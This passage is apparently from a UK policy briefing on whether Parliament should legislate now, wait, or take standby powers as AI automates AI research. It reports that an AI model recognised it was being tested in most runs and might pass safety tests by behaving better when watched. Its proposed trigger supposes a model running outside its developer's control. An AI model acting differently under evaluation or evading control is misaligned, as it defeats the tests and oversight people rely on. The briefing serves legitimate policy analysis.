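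AI companies also report that their models are doing much more of their research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's figure that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. At OpenAI, each researcher directs nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for each day they work themselves, up from half a day at the start of the year, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog's summary of the AISI letter.

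Those figures measure activity, which may grow much faster than progress. METR tried to measure progress using Anthropic's internal data. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, told MPs that METR found the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic broadly agreed.

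Some evidence also points to slower progress. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether frontier models could discover a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite running experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is an early result based on a single human invention, but it does test for original ideas, and an agent might do a quarter of a laboratory's work without having many of them. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the day after the letter, accepts that progress could slow down or speed up.

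Forecasts that give dates differ by decades. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, AI takes over most AI research during 2027, though several of the five thought a later date more likely. In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. That is two months after the earliest date in the table and ten months before the narrow bill's middle case. OpenAI has commercial reasons to sound ambitious, but it also controls much of the work needed to meet the goal.

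Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's largest effects would take decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. That may be true of hospitals and law firms, but it applies less clearly to an AI company using its own models for research. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Someone who expects slow progress can therefore still think fast progress is likely enough to prepare for.

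Experts at a workshop at Georgetown University in July 2025 disagreed about how far the automation of AI research would go. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the workshop's report, sets out the assumptions behind their disagreement and the evidence that might resolve it. Ministers will have to decide when to introduce a bill before most of that evidence is available.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Governments can easily change the course of a new technology, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and the public depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive. Collingridge used leaded petrol as an example. By the time people began to worry about its effects on children, manufacturers had designed engines that needed it and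 refineries had invested in producing it. Britain did not end general sales of leaded petrol until 2000.

Collingridge wanted governments to prefer decisions they could easily reverse, rather than always to act early. He also wanted them to actively look for signs that they had made a mistake. Economists make a similar point about option value, which is the benefit of leaving a choice open until better information arrives.

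The value of keeping options open can be a reason to legislate, although it is often used as an argument for delay. If Parliament waits, it may be able to write a better law, but if a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model in the meantime, the government can no longer keep that model out of circulation. A short Act with a sensible power to amend it would close off fewer choices than a long Act or an accident would.

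### Legislating now

Supporters of early legislation argue that the government cannot get useful powers quickly in a crisis. Parliament can pass an emergency Act in a day, but AISI cannot hire inspectors or agree how to handle a company's secrets in that time. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the speed of AI compared with the speed of governments kept her awake at night.

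An early Act would also produce evidence. At present, developers decide what Parliament sees. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic refused to give Liam Byrne's committee METR's unredacted report, because the missing passages were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. Byrne asked again the same day for a copy in confidence, with a deadline of 11 December (Byrne, 2026). Anthropic admitted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. A government that waits to learn more before legislating may learn little without a legal right to the information.

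The urgency argument supports some bills more than others. *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) calls for a cross-cutting Act based on broad principles. Such an Act might be worth having, but most companies would not know what to do until regulations or codes explained how to apply its principles. Based on the figures in the table, those would take nine to 14 months.

The best argument against legislating early is that Parliament may regulate the wrong thing. According to ai-monitor's summary of the AISI letter, companies use their most capable models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. An Act written in 2024 would probably have applied only at release. MPs can now avoid that mistake, but they may be making another that nobody has noticed yet. This risk is a reason to keep the first Act short and easy to amend.

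### Waiting

A strong argument for waiting to legislate is that safety tests may be unreliable. According to ai-monitor, AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of runs, even though the testers had tried to disguise the tests. If the law had let developers sell any model that passed a safety test, some models might have passed because they behaved better when watched.

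Rules can also be hard to change once companies and officials have organised themselves around them. In the University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*, the researcher Trein describes the EU's framework as so heavy and politically difficult that it has been hard to adjust to new evidence. The EU did postpone its high-risk duties in 2026, but only just before they were due to apply. According to the study, American state laws are more concrete and easier to adapt. That is an argument for narrow Acts that respond to known problems, which several states passed while Britain was waiting.

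Neither argument is a strong objection to a duty to give AISI access or to report incidents, since Parliament can impose both duties without fixing any test in law.

### Whether a law would delay access to models

The other argument for waiting is that regulation would keep new models out of Britain. Smith made this argument against the cyber bill's clause on AI agents, relying on GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*.

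GovAI's researchers listed 375 language models and model versions that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. They counted a release as delayed or withheld if it reached Britain or the EU later than the United States, or not at all. Companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. These percentages combine short delays with models that never arrived, so they do not show how long people waited.

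The researchers then used public sources to judge the most likely reason in each of 68 cases. They tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other problems, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. This is reasonable evidence that regulation delays some releases, but not proof, because outsiders were inferring companies' motives, and a company short of computing power may prefer to blame a regulator.

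That regulation was mostly data protection law, particularly the rules on training models with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, and Figueiredo (2026) reported the same in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. But the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the period, when the Commission could not yet fine anyone. The study therefore cannot show what an enforced law on frontier safety would do.

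Its other findings make the risk look smaller. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The EU waited once, for 71 days, when Anthropic held back the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though European developers could use the model through its programming interface from the start. Meta accounted for a disproportionate share of the delayed and withheld releases, delaying or withholding about 15% of its releases in Britain and 26% in the EU. Delays became rarer over time, and GovAI found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026.

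Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, and GovAI thinks the EU's higher figure probably reflects tougher enforcement and slower clarification of the rules. If a frontier Act raised Britain's figure from 7% to 11%, the four companies would delay or withhold about two more releases a year, at the average rate for the period. That would do real harm, particularly if one of the two were important for cyber defence. Parliament could reduce that harm by letting AISI test a model without making the developer wait for the result.

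GovAI also suggests that American national security concerns may now hinder European access more than regulation does. Britain's loss of access in September 2026, four months after the end of the study's data, fits that view.

### Standby powers

A standby power is one that Parliament grants in advance but ministers can use only when a stated condition, or trigger, is met. It is a compromise between acting early and waiting, because the government has the power ready without yet imposing most of the regulatory burden.

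Banking shows why it can be useful to have powers in place before a crisis. When savers rushed to withdraw their money from Northern Rock in September 2007, Britain had no special law for taking over a failing bank. The government supported Northern Rock with loans and guarantees for five months before nationalising it under an emergency Act that Parliament passed in three days. The Banking Act 2009 then gave the Bank of England permanent powers to deal with failing banks. In March 2023 it used them to sell the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank to HSBC over a weekend. Regulators already knew the bank's finances because banks have to report them regularly.

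Some people at the AI companies want something similar. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American policy institute. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement.

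A simple calculation shows when each approach makes sense. Suppose a serious accident would cause 100 units of damage if the government had no powers. An Act now would cost 8 units in paperwork, delayed models and mistakes, but cut the damage to 50. Standby powers would cost 2 units, but reduce the damage only to 70, because officials might use them late. Waiting would cost nothing unless the accident happened. The table shows the expected cost of each choice.

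| Chance of an early accident | Wait | Standby powers | Act now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| 20% | 20 | 16 | 18 |
| 40% | 40 | 30 | 28 |

Waiting is cheapest if the chance of an early accident is below about 7%, standby powers between 7% and 30%, and a full Act above that. An early accident is one that happens after an Act begun now would take effect but before a later one would. An accident in mid-2027 would come too soon for any of these choices to help.

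The numbers are invented, so how the result changes with them is more useful than the result itself. If a narrow Act cost 3 units instead of 8 and worked equally well, it would have the lowest expected cost whenever the chance was above 6%. If the trigger were so unreliable that standby powers reduced the damage only to 90, they would never have the lowest expected cost. Ministers can do little about the uncertainty in the forecasts, but they can reduce the cost of the Act and make the trigger more reliable.

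### A workable trigger

A trigger for frontier AI could have three conditions, any one of which would be enough:

1. An independent evaluator finds that a developer's models are improving at least four times as fast as in 2024 and 2025.
2. A developer lets AI systems choose and run the main experiments for its next frontier model without a person's approval.
3. A model is running outside its developer's control, and the developer has not been able to stop it within 24 hours.

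Basing a threshold on the share of research that AI does would be a mistake. Anthropic's figure rose by 25 percentage points in five months, so a 50% threshold might be out of date before the bill reached committee.

AISI's director would certify that a condition had been met and publish the reasons, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. The minister would then have 48 hours to activate the powers or explain to Parliament why not. The powers would let ministers demand immediate access to a model, suspend its availability in Britain, and require human approval for major experiments carried out there. They would lapse after 30 days unless both Houses voted to extend them, and the company could ask a judge for an urgent review. The Banking Act divides responsibility in a similar way, since the Prudential Regulation Authority decides whether a bank is failing and the Bank of England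 decides what to do about it. AISI would need legal independence for this role, because its director currently answers to ministers.

The trigger would fail if AISI could not see the evidence. Only the developer knows how fast its unreleased models are improving and who approves its experiments. GovAI recommends that governments require companies to report such indicators, including how they divide their research spending and whether they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. It also recommends placing auditors inside the companies. These duties have to apply all the time, so an Act containing only standby powers would not work. A narrow Act would be sensible if its access and reporting duties began at once and the power to restrict a model took effect only when the trigger was met.

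Even with good data, the certificate might come late. An evaluator may need a few months of results to be confident that progress has quadrupled, and AI capabilities could double in that time. The condition about human approval is meant to give an earlier warning, but a company could satisfy it by having an employee approve hundreds of experiments a day.

Ministers or officials might also hesitate to declare an AI emergency. The World Health Organization learned of the Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare an international emergency until August, and an independent panel later criticised the delay. Declaring an AI emergency would anger a powerful company and perhaps the American government, so a minister would be tempted to ask for one more test. The duty to explain a refusal to Parliament would make delay more embarrassing but would not prevent it.

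A false alarm is also possible. Owen and Bye's results suggest that models could improve very quickly on well-specified tasks while remaining poor at original research. Thirty days of restrictions on a harmless model would annoy customers and make ministers less willing to use the power again.

The largest weakness is that ministers could not make Anthropic or OpenAI stop an experiment in the United States, though they could enforce the powers against Google DeepMind's work in London and suspend any model's availability in Britain. The employees who wanted an option to slow down appealed to the US government.
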